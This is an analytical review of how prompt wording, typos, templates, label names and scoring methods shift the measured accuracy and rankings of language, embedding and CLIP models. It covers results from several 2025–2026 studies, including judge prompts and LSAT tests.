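The table shows each model's average zero-shot accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and the number of points it lost under five of the changes. A negative number is a gain.

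| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Typos | Runs of spaces | Quotation marks | Persona | New sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 4.28 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 4.50 | 0.77 | 4.01 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 4.64 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 1.23 | 16.47 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 2.49 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
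| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 5.49 | 6.65 | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 5.56 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −2.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.32 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | −1.78 |

The study's headline result, a drop in average performance of up to about 21%, comes from Llama 3.1 8B when the text was in quotation marks. Its accuracy halved from 43.48% to 21.87%, which is close to guessing. No other model in the table lost more than 17 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 6.49.

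Typos lowered every model's score much more than paraphrases did. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.28 points to typos and 6.49 to runs of spaces, but no more than 0.38 to any of the three kinds of paraphrase. Among the open models, the largest loss to a paraphrase was 1.18 points, and both Llama 3.1 models improved. Romanou and colleagues raise the possibility that GPT-4o tidies up the questions when it paraphrases them, which makes them easier. Paraphrases written by people might lower scores more.

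The results also depend on how heavily the text is changed. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of being selected for typos, which is far more than most people make. In a further test of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose, so fewer typos would have done less harm. The comparison shows that models handle a clean paraphrase better than badly damaged text, but it can't establish how much one typo affects accuracy relative to one paraphrase.

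GPT-5 is the exception among the paraphrase results, with a loss of up to 5.66 points. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, and even on the original questions it scored below Qwen3-4B, a small open model. These figures may not hold when GPT-5 reasons at length. The loss also varied greatly by benchmark. Resampling the six benchmarks gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 12.35 points.

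They directly tested the effect of reasoning only for Claude Opus 4.5, using typos, missing function words and runs of spaces. These changes lowered the model's accuracy by 2.79 points without written reasoning and by 2.38 points with it, so reasoning removed only about 15% of the loss. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because this analysis left out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer.

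Solved examples in the prompt didn't reliably help either. The quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 27.34 points with examples and by 16.47 without. On the two benchmarks without answer options, Romanou and colleagues tested only Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the coding benchmark from 37.20% to 0.92%, largely because the model copied split words into its code, which failed to run. On the mathematical problems, added material lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 11.33 points but raised Llama 3.3 70B's by 11.83.

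### Why some changes alter the ranking

People often use leaderboards to choose between models. A new prompt that changes the ranking can lead them to choose a different model, even if the average score stays the same. If the prompt instead lowers every score by 8 points, they will still choose the same model. But that drop matters to someone who needs an absolute figure, such as a company deciding whether a classifier is accurate enough to run unsupervised.

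Let $g$ be model A's average lead over model B across many prompts. Let $a_p$ and $b_p$ be the amounts by which prompt $p$ moves each model above or below its own average. A's lead under that prompt is

$$d_p = g + (a_p - b_p)$$

If the prompt moves both models equally, the last two terms cancel and the lead remains $g$. The order changes only when the prompt favours B by more than $g$. How often this happens depends on the standard deviation of the lead,

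$$\sigma_d = \sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores across prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those scores.

Suppose both standard deviations are 2 points and the correlation is 0.5, so $\sigma_d$ is also 2 points. If the lead is normally distributed, a model that is 0.5 points better on average will lose to the other on about 40% of prompts. With an average lead of 2 points, it will lose on about 16% of prompts, and with 6 points, on about 0.1%. A lower correlation makes reversals more common. The evidence that good formats and templates carry over poorly between models suggests that the correlation is often low.

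Brittlebench's results fit this account. Typos lowered the scores of the six open models by 7.1 to 9.3 points each, and the order of their average scores stayed the same. Changing the sentence structure had much smaller effects, but it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 0.88 points and raised Llama 3.1 70B's by 2.37. The two models had been 1.74 points apart, so their order reversed.

Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. They ranked the models separately on each benchmark and didn't include GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Any difference in order counts as a change, even two adjacent models swapping places, so the figure measures how often rankings change but not by how much.

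Spearman's rank correlation measures how much the rankings changed, and is 1 when two rankings are identical. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94, and three separate swaps lower it to 0.83. Without solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.84 for a new sentence structure and 0.82 for typos. Typos therefore changed the rankings on individual benchmarks only slightly more than new sentence structures did, although they lowered accuracy far more. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the rankings most, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. With solved examples in the prompt, the correlations were higher for nearly every change, and the one for typos reached 0.95.

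The ranking is steadier when scores are averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Without solved examples, 9 of the 15 changes do not alter the order of the open models, and each of the other six swaps one neighbouring pair. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B change places four times. The other two swaps involve Qwen models about 3 points apart. None of the changes closes the 9-point gap between the lowest Qwen model and the highest Llama model.

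### Choosing prompts to win a ranking

People can also change rankings deliberately by choosing particular prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied this in *One prompt is not enough* for embedding models, which turn a text into an embedding much as CLIP's text encoder does. Other programs then use the embeddings to search, classify or group texts. Many recent embedding models accept a short instruction with each text, and the MTEB leaderboard tests them with a single instruction per task, which a model's developers can supply themselves.

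Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six open models on 11 tasks, three of them classification. Three language models wrote the instructions, and about 40 per task remained after near-duplicates were removed. With the standard instructions, KaLM and Qwen3 took the first two places, e5-large came third, and three sizes of BGE took the last three. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave one model its best instruction on every task and the others their worst, they could put any of the six first, including the smallest BGE model, which had been last.

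This is an upper limit on manipulation, since the developers of one model can't normally choose the instructions for its competitors. In a more realistic test, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave one model its best instructions and kept the standard ones for the others. The largest BGE model then rose from fifth place to third, overtaking e5-large. That result is uncertain, because when they resampled the tasks and instructions, the BGE model's average rank was 3.9 and e5-large's was 3.1, with both 90% intervals running from third to fourth place. KaLM and Qwen3 kept the top two places in every such test. Their average ranks with the standard instructions were 1.46 and 1.54, so either is about equally likely to come first.

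Part of BGE's improvement comes from a better description of the task. The leaderboard uses BGE's standard instruction, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:", even for classifying the sentiment of tweets. Replacing it with an instruction that mentions sentiment corrects an unsuitable prompt, so the gain doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone. Similarly, when classifying Amazon reviews, KaLM scored 95.8% with an instruction that named the kind of statement to detect and 80.8% with "Assign a category to this text:".

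All six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, and Kostiuk and Enevoldsen used only English data. They note that larger and commercial models may be more or less sensitive, so their results show how much instructions can change the ranking of small embedding models, but not whether the ranking of larger ones would change as easily.

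## Why can a rewording that keeps the meaning change the answer?

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can produce different numbers in a model. CLIP compares embeddings and a language model compares token probabilities, and neither procedure checks whether two prompts have the same meaning.

### Ambiguous names and unfamiliar phrasing

Some class names have two meanings. If the prompt uses the bare name "crane" for both the bird and the machine in ImageNet, the text encoder returns the same embedding for both classes, so every picture is equally similar to both. If the program breaks the tie by choosing the class listed first, the other class scores 0%. This lowers accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.1 points, because each class makes up a thousandth of the test set, but it would lower accuracy far more in a test with ten classes.

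In a collection of pet photographs, "boxer" means the dog, but the word's embedding also has to represent the athlete, so it probably lies further from pictures of the dog than an unambiguous name's would. The classifier may then assign some of those pictures to another breed with a clearer name. Adding "a type of pet" to the prompt moves its embedding towards the dog. Such ambiguity may explain part of the 2.4 points that SigLIP 2 gained when Volkov and colleagues replaced ImageNet's original class names with OpenAI's edited ones.

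"A photo of a crane" is as ambiguous as "crane", since people photograph both birds and machines, so ambiguity can't explain why the longer prompt should work better. CLIP's developers attributed the benefit of this template to the captions in the training data. Most of those captions are full sentences about a picture and few are single words, so a bare class name is an unusual input for the text encoder. Hyper3-CLIP is an extreme case of sensitivity to phrasing, as it failed with terse templates such as "food : {}.".

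### When the template itself resembles the picture

A template also has its own embedding, and some pictures lie closer to it than others. In *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this closeness template-sample similarity. They measure it as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and of the template with the class name left blank. They argue that this similarity biases CLIP's answers even though it carries no information about the class.

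A template can change the answer only if it changes the picture's similarity to some classes' phrases more than to others. If a picture's similarity to the full phrase were just its similarity to the class name plus its similarity to the template, the template would add the same amount to every class's score, and the same class would win. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the precise mechanism remains unclear.

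Adding a template to the class names changes many of CLIP's answers. Across eleven datasets, it raised average accuracy from 62.12% with bare class names to 64.00%. But the answers for 4.93% of the pictures went from right to wrong, which means that about 6.8% went from wrong to right. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, 9.79% went from right to wrong, and accuracy fell from 46.38% to 42.38%. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 points on DTD, a set of textures, but rose on the other nine datasets.

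Zhang and colleagues sorted the EuroSAT pictures by their similarity to the template and divided them into groups of 400. They found a very strong correlation between a group's similarity and the classifier's accuracy on it. But the paper reports this correlation as 0.9 in one place and −0.98 in another, and because the signs are opposite, it's unclear from the paper whether pictures that resemble the template are easier or harder to classify. Averaging within groups also removes much of the variation between pictures, so the correlation for individual pictures is probably weaker.

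They then tried to offset the effect with empty prompts, which fill the template with a word for nothing, such as "a photo of nothing" or "a photo of emptiness". GPT-4 supplied 100 such words and phrases, and they kept the 25 most similar to the class names on average. An empty prompt names no class, so they reasoned that it should be equally similar to every picture. They trained CLIP towards that target, first without labels and then alongside ordinary training on a few labelled pictures per class.

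With one labelled picture per class, fine-tuning with the correction reached an average accuracy of 73.6%, compared with 72.5% without it. About half of that gain came from EuroSAT, where accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.4%. The average gain on the other ten datasets was about 0.6 points. In another test on five datasets, moving all the pictures closer to the empty template or further from it lowered average accuracy. This suggests that evening out the similarities helps, but raising or lowering them all doesn't.

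The corrected model learns from labelled examples of the task, which makes it a few-shot classifier, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about zero-shot errors. It suggests that uneven similarity to the template does some harm, mostly on satellite images.

### A formula for prompt bias

In *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, Mehta and Harchaoui (2025) define mathematically how badly a set of prompts fits a task. An ordinary classifier learns to go directly from a picture to its label. They describe a zero-shot classifier as going through captions, with training connecting pictures to captions and the prompts connecting captions to labels.

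Take one class, and let $z$ be a caption. Let $g_{\text{prompt}}(z)$ be the probability of the class given that caption, according to the prompts, and let $g_{\text{true}}(z)$ be the actual probability among the test pictures. Prompt bias is the average squared difference between the two:

$$\text{prompt bias} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\big(g_{\text{prompt}}(z) - g_{\text{true}}(z)\big)^2\right]$$

The average is over the captions that would go with the test pictures. Suppose half of the pictures captioned "crane at sunset" show the bird, but the prompts imply that 90% do. The difference is 0.4, so this caption contributes 0.4² = 0.16 to the average, weighted by how often it occurs.

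Their theorem compares the indirect route with the best possible direct prediction, assuming that a picture would have the same captions in the test as in the training data. The squared difference between the two predictions is then at most a constant times the sum of the prompt bias and the residual dependence. Residual dependence measures what the picture reveals about the label beyond what its caption reveals, so changing the prompt cannot reduce it. Having too little training data or too few prompts adds further error.

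The theorem sets an upper limit on the error, so a high prompt bias doesn't prove that accuracy is low. But the theorem helps explain why a seemingly harmless rewording can change the answer. Two phrases that people treat as equivalent may occur in the captions of different pictures. If captions of satellite pictures use "image" more often than "photo", the two words would not be interchangeable on EuroSAT. That would fit the large effect Li and colleagues found there when they replaced "photo" with other words.

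Mehta and Harchaoui used ImageNet pictures from the photo site Flickr that still had their original captions to test how much prompt bias matters. They set some of these pictures aside as a source of prompts. For each class, they sampled captions from the set-aside pictures of that class and combined them in place of fixed templates. They compared the results with those from 18 standard templates, using three CLIP-type models and three sets of 50 classes.

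About ten captions per class were enough to beat the templates, and accuracy levelled off at about 100 captions per class. One of the largest gains in accuracy was almost 15 points. Real captions can therefore work much better than standard templates, at least for these models, which Mehta and Harchaoui chose partly because they still had room to improve.

Natural phrasing explains only part of the gain. Captions may also mention places, colours or other objects that often appear with a class. Sampling captions by class also requires the labels of the pictures they came from, which someone evaluating a zero-shot classifier normally wouldn't use.

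Mehta and Harchaoui also had the language model Llama 3 write descriptions of each class, which requires no labelled pictures. On the texture dataset, the descriptions did far better than default templates such as "a photo of a {} thing". For two models, they raised the share of pictures whose correct class was among the five highest-scoring ones by nearly 20 percentage points. But on the flower dataset, the single template "a photo of a {}, a type of flower" often did better than the descriptions. A short prompt can evidently work well on a dataset if it supplies the right context.

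### Why a language model favours some answers

A language model divides its probability among all possible continuations, so different wordings of the same answer take probability from each other. Holtzman and colleagues (2021) named this surface-form competition. Suppose that, after a favourable review, a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to "good", 0.20 to "positive", 0.15 to "great" and 0.22 to "negative". The three favourable words total 0.60, but if the only labels are "positive" and "negative", the classifier outputs "negative" because 0.22 is higher than 0.20. Renaming the "positive" label "good" would reverse the result. Listing the permitted labels in the prompt may reduce the problem by making other wordings less likely.

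Some labels are also more probable than others before the model has seen the text. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives the example of classes called "good" and "atrocious". "Good" is much more common in the training data, so it has an advantage regardless of the review.

Zhao and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The evaluator replaces the review with a content-free input, such as "N/A" or an empty text, and records the probability of each label. These probabilities should be equal, so any difference between them is an estimate of the model's bias. To offset that bias, the evaluator divides each label's probability for the real review by its probability for the content-free input.

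The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for an unfavourable film review. The evaluator has named the positive class "good" and is choosing between two names for the negative class.

| Class name | Probability with the review | Probability with "N/A" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| atrocious | 0.02 | 0.005 | 4.0 |
| bad | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2.0 |

If the negative class is named "atrocious", the uncorrected probabilities favour "good" by 0.06 to 0.02. Dividing each word's probability by its probability without any content makes "atrocious" win by 4.0 to 0.67, because the review made that word four times as likely. If the negative class is named "bad", it wins both before and after the correction. Changing the name from "bad" to "atrocious" therefore changes the uncorrected answer but not the corrected one. In logarithms, this division becomes the subtraction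 that Biderman and colleagues list among the common scoring methods.

However, no input is perfectly neutral. "N/A" in place of a review might suggest that something is missing or wrong, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense average the probabilities over five content-free inputs, including an empty text, a single space and "Lorem ipsum".

Using option letters avoids differences between class names, but Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that language models tend to favour particular letters, and attributed this mainly to the models' prior probabilities for the letters themselves. Suppose the content of a question makes the right answer 1.3 times as likely as the wrong one, but the model gives "A" 1.5 times the probability of "B" whatever the options are. The right answer then wins by 1.95 to 1 if it is listed as A, but loses by 1.3 to 1.5 if it is listed as B. Swapping the two options therefore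 changes the model's answer, although the question and the options stay the same. An evaluator who always lists the classes in one order can't detect this.

### Label length

Calibration is harder when the labels have different lengths, because unadjusted probabilities favour short ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often when it sorted questions from Yahoo by topic without solved examples.

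Averaging over the tokens, known as length normalisation, removes the penalty on long labels but can favour them too much. With normalisation, the same model chose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is almost certain to follow "Business &". Suppose the three tokens of that label have probabilities of 0.04, 0.5 and 0.98, and "Health" is a single token with a probability of 0.10. The product for "Business & Finance" is about 0.02, so the model chooses "Health". The geometric mean, the cube root of that product, is 0.27, so the model chooses "Business & Finance" instead. Most of that label's advantage comes from tokens that are predictable once the label has begun and whose probabilities depend little on the question.

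Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense combine the two corrections. They first take the geometric mean of the token probabilities and then divide by the label's prior from the content-free inputs:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{1/n}}{P_{\text{baseline}}(y)}$$

Here $x$ is the text to classify, $y$ is a label of $n$ tokens, and the denominator is the label's prior. They tested the method on eight datasets, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights all classes equally. With five solved examples in the prompt, the method beat the next-best one by 6.9 to 8.8 points on average, depending on the model. Without examples, it was still ahead on most datasets and models.

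The correction can also lower a model's score. On news topics with five solved examples, it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score from 83.8 to 78.0. The examples already covered all four topics, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard the adjustment as unnecessary there. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopaedia topics, dividing by the prior without first correcting for length reduced the same model's score from 83.4 to 1.0, because long labels then scored highest almost regardless of the text.

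The prompts in these tests didn't list the labels, so the models had to predict the evaluator's wording for them. Label priors may matter less when the prompt lists every label. The results show that differences in wording can produce large errors, but not how large those errors are when the labels are listed.

### Conventions that the class name leaves out

Even a clear and familiar class name can mislead a model if the annotators used it in an unusual way. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories. The dataset's creators never published definitions of the categories. The audit found that "budget" included cheques and requests for campaign contributions, "presentation" included press releases, and "resume" included business cards.

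Larson and Leach tested whether stating such conventions helps. They gave four language models the text of each page with one of three prompts. The first listed only the category names. The second added definitions based on what the categories contain in RVL-CDIP, and the third added general, dictionary-style definitions instead. They tested these prompts on RVL-CDIP and on a new collection of about 1,000 pages from other sources, with the same category names.

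| Model | RVL-CDIP: names | RVL-CDIP: dataset definitions | RVL-CDIP: dictionary definitions | New pages: names | New pages: dataset definitions | New pages: dictionary definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.6% | 73.8% | 67.8% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.6% | 70.6% | 64.8% | 84.3% | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.3% | 63.6% | 58.6% | 85.4% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
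| Mistral 7B | 57.0% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 78.2% | 76.4% | 68.3% |

For Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b, the dataset definitions raised accuracy on RVL-CDIP by about 6 points, while the dictionary definitions made almost no difference. Extra detail alone didn't help, so the improvement came from information about the dataset's conventions. Neither model improved significantly on the new pages, where those conventions don't apply. Qwen 3 32B gained 1.3 points on RVL-CDIP from the dataset definitions but lost 3.8 on the new pages.

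Unstated conventions don't explain Mistral 7B's results. The dataset definitions lowered its accuracy on both collections, and dictionary definitions lowered it by 9.9 points on the new pages, although they should describe the categories correctly. Some models evidently handle longer prompts worse even when the added information is accurate.

Larson and Leach had to inspect labelled pages to write the dataset definitions, so the definitions add information that an ordinary rewording doesn't. Even a person couldn't have supplied this information from the category names alone. When accuracy rises with such definitions, part of the original shortfall came from missing information about the labels, and that part is weak evidence of how well the model can recognise the documents.

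The same problem occurs in other datasets. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the prediction methods in 24 published papers with Jev, a model built to return a probability for every option in a question. They wrote the questions from the papers' label definitions and gave Jev no labelled examples. Jev scored below the original method on 34 of the 46 test sets. Šuppa and Kopčan judged that the main cause was a convention not stated in the class name for 18 of those 34, and a large label set for four.

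One of the datasets has a class called "Incitement to Violence", which its annotators also used for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev appeared to apply the label literally and chose it for 85 posts, while the annotators chose it for 150. Replacing "incitement" with a synonym would be unlikely to make the counts match, because the synonym wouldn't indicate that the label also covers these other posts.

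The count of 18 depends on judgement. A language model proposed a cause for each test set, and one of the two researchers checked it. Their agreement was 0.67 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.86), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Šuppa and Kopčan also tested this explanation. An automated search had already used labelled examples to write better questions, which contained 65 sentences stating a convention. Adding only those sentences to the original questions raised the score by an average of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4), after calibration for how common each class was. Using the improved questions in full raised it by 14.4 points. Removing the convention sentences from the improved questions lowered the score by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant and not clearly different from the effect of removing the same amount of other text. Stating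 the conventions therefore helps, but it explains only a small part of the improvement.

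## Is the sensitivity in the model or in the way its answers are scored?

A new prompt can lower a model's score even when the model still picks the right answer, because the scoring rule may not recognise an answer that is worded differently. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that these scoring failures account for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies.

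### The case against rigid scoring

Hua and colleagues tested seven models (four small open ones, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Three of the benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) have multiple-choice science questions. The templates for these three keep the question and the options but change the instruction, the option labels and the form of the reply. One template specifies the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", while another numbers the options and ends with "Response:".

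The study scored the open models' multiple-choice answers in two ways. The usual method takes the option with the highest log-probability. In the other, the tested model writes a reply, and a second language model (the LLM judge, here Gemini 2.0 Flash) compares it with the correct answer, ignoring any explanation.

The scoring method made a large difference for Gemma-2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Under the usual rule, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. With the judge, it averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Gemma-2 could evidently answer most of the questions under every template, but the log-probabilities didn't always reflect this. A likely reason is that a model told to reply "I have chosen option" will start with "I", so a rule that compares the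 options at that point ranks continuations the model was unlikely to produce.

The paper also gives a range of 0.17, or 17 points, for Gemma-2's accuracy with the judge. This can't be right, because the range of 12 numbers is at most about five times their standard deviation ($\sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$), so the range here can be at most about 2.5 points. A range of 0.017 would fit, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.

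The judge also made the model rankings more stable. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of templates.

| Benchmark | Usual rule, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Only the first two columns compare the scoring methods on the same models. The correlations for all seven models are higher partly because the models' scores are more spread out. On ARC-Challenge, the three proprietary models average 94% or more and the four open models average 90% or less, so small changes in score rarely reverse the order of the two groups. Among the four open models, the GPQA rankings remain unstable even with the judge.

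A well-designed scoring program can work as well as a judge. For MATH, a benchmark of mathematical problems, the program simplifies formulas and checks whether two expressions are equivalent, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. For NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the usual rule counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". Using the judge instead raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.87.

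Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in older models. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation across prompts from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Several of the studies that first reported large effects of wording used Llama 2, so their scoring rules may have inflated some of those effects.

However, the multiple-choice comparison changes two things at once. The judge marks a reply that the model has written, possibly with an explanation, while the usual rule uses probabilities and no written reply. Some of the improvement may come from having the model write an answer and some from better marking. Extracting the chosen option from the same written replies with a simple program would separate the two effects.

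### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked using all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. The table shows how often a question received the same mark, right or wrong, under every template.

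| Benchmark | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |

On GPQA, whether Gemma-2 answered correctly depended on the template for 24 of the 50 questions. Rigid scoring can't explain this because people marked the answers, and random sampling can't because the models always chose the most probable next token. GPQA's questions are very difficult, and the wording may easily change a model's answers when it is close to guessing. The MATH figure is harder to interpret because the solved examples in the prompt also changed with the template.

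Hua and colleagues conclude from the overall agreement that templates have minimal impact on correctness. Their results support this for average accuracy on most of the benchmarks, where gains on some questions offset losses on others, but not for individual answers to hard questions. Someone who uses a classifier to screen job applications, for example, needs to know whether a different template would change the decision about a particular applicant.

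### Judges also depend on wording

An LLM judge has its own prompt, so using one may move the sensitivity from the tested model to the judge. Hua and colleagues tested this in part by replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge. For six of the seven models, the average accuracy and its standard deviation barely changed. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Most of its apparent sensitivity therefore came from the judge.

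Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested whether the wording of a judge's prompt affects its verdicts, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a question. One prompt began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. Yagubyan ran each prompt 20 times per judge on ten questions. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

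The sample is too small for a precise estimate. A 95% interval would run from about 11% to 47% even if the 20 cases were independent, and they aren't fully independent because both judges saw the same ten questions. Chance may also account for some of the changes. In the main experiment, which used 29 questions and the same prompt every time, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict.

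The task was also harder than the one in Hua and colleagues' study. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, which the judges rated 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. Deciding which of two such answers is better is much less clear-cut than checking whether "option C" matches the correct answer. In Hua and colleagues' study, the students who marked a sample of answers agreed closely with the judge on the multiple-choice benchmarks, with a kappa of at least 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On NarrativeQA, where an answer can be phrased in many ways, kappa was only 0.67.

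Other tests of judges suggest that the type of decision matters. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that judges were robust on two safety benchmarks but less so on Persuade, probably because Persuade has more than two possible grades. In a test with paraphrases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on Persuade was only 40%. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how robots behave around people, scoring 273 episodes a second time reproduced every outcome. The judge also agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of sampled items. These results are good evidence that a judge can be consistent with a fixed prompt, but they don't show what would happen if the prompt changed.

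### Classifiers that give no written answer

Some classifiers, such as CLIP or a language model that compares label probabilities, give no written answer, so an LLM judge can't help. Misread replies therefore can't explain the 4.6-point gap between SigLIP 2's best and worst templates on ImageNet, or the gaps of 22 to 24 points between prompt pairs for two of the models tested on CT scans.

Evaluators can often score a language model either by the probabilities it assigns to the answer options or by the answer it writes, and the right choice depends on what they want to measure. If a company's software will select the most probable option letter, a wrong letter is a real error, but in a test of how much science the model knows, a wrong letter may result from the scoring method.

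*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, provides an example with only two possible answers, to flag a text or not, each with its own letter. The table shows results on a benchmark called Ethics for the original prompt, a prompt with the two letters swapped, and a reworded prompt with the letters in their original places. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable texts that the model flagged, followed by the miss rate, which is the share of unacceptable texts that it didn't flag.

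| Model | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Instructions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 0% | 42% / 17% | 93% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% / 47% | 20% / 25% | 12% / 51% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |

Swapping the letters made Gemma-2 go from flagging too many texts to flagging too few, although the texts and the policy stayed the same. A preference for one of the letters would produce this reversal. The same size of Gemma-2 was very stable on ARC-Challenge when a judge marked its written answers.

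Rewording the instructions had a much smaller effect on this benchmark, at most 7 points. But on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, rewording them lowered Llama 3.1 8B's false-alarm rate from 97% to 49%. A classifier with a fixed set of answers can be sensitive to both the answer letters and the wording of its instructions.

### Have stronger models outgrown the problem?

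The models in these comparisons are mostly small or date from 2025 or earlier. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested six larger reasoning models and two small ones on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ku compared three prompts: a minimal one, one that told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a prescribed method, and one that told it to give only the letter of its answer.

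A small test can miss a real difference between two prompts, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that they work equally well. Ku therefore also used equivalence tests, which a pair of prompts passes only if the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points. The table shows each model's accuracy on 1,037 questions and how many of nine equivalence tests it passed.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Expert role and method | Letter only | Equivalence tests passed |
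|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 5 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 of 9 |

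These are strong results for the best models, but the questions were easy for them. GPT-5 missed only about 12 of the 1,037 with the minimal prompt, so its score had little room to change. A harder test might reveal differences that this one can't.

Failing the equivalence test is also weak evidence that the small models are more sensitive to prompts, since their average accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points. When Ku shuffled the answer options, the 7B model went from right to wrong on 150 questions and from wrong to right on 158. With that many changes, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. If rewording has a similar effect on individual answers, the model couldn't pass a 2-point equivalence test on this many questions even if its average accuracy stayed the same. Much of the instability also occurs without a change to the prompt. In five runs with the same prompt, the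 7B model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of the questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

A smaller test set could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. On an official LSAT of 77 questions, the Llama-based model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts. That difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set of 1,037 questions.

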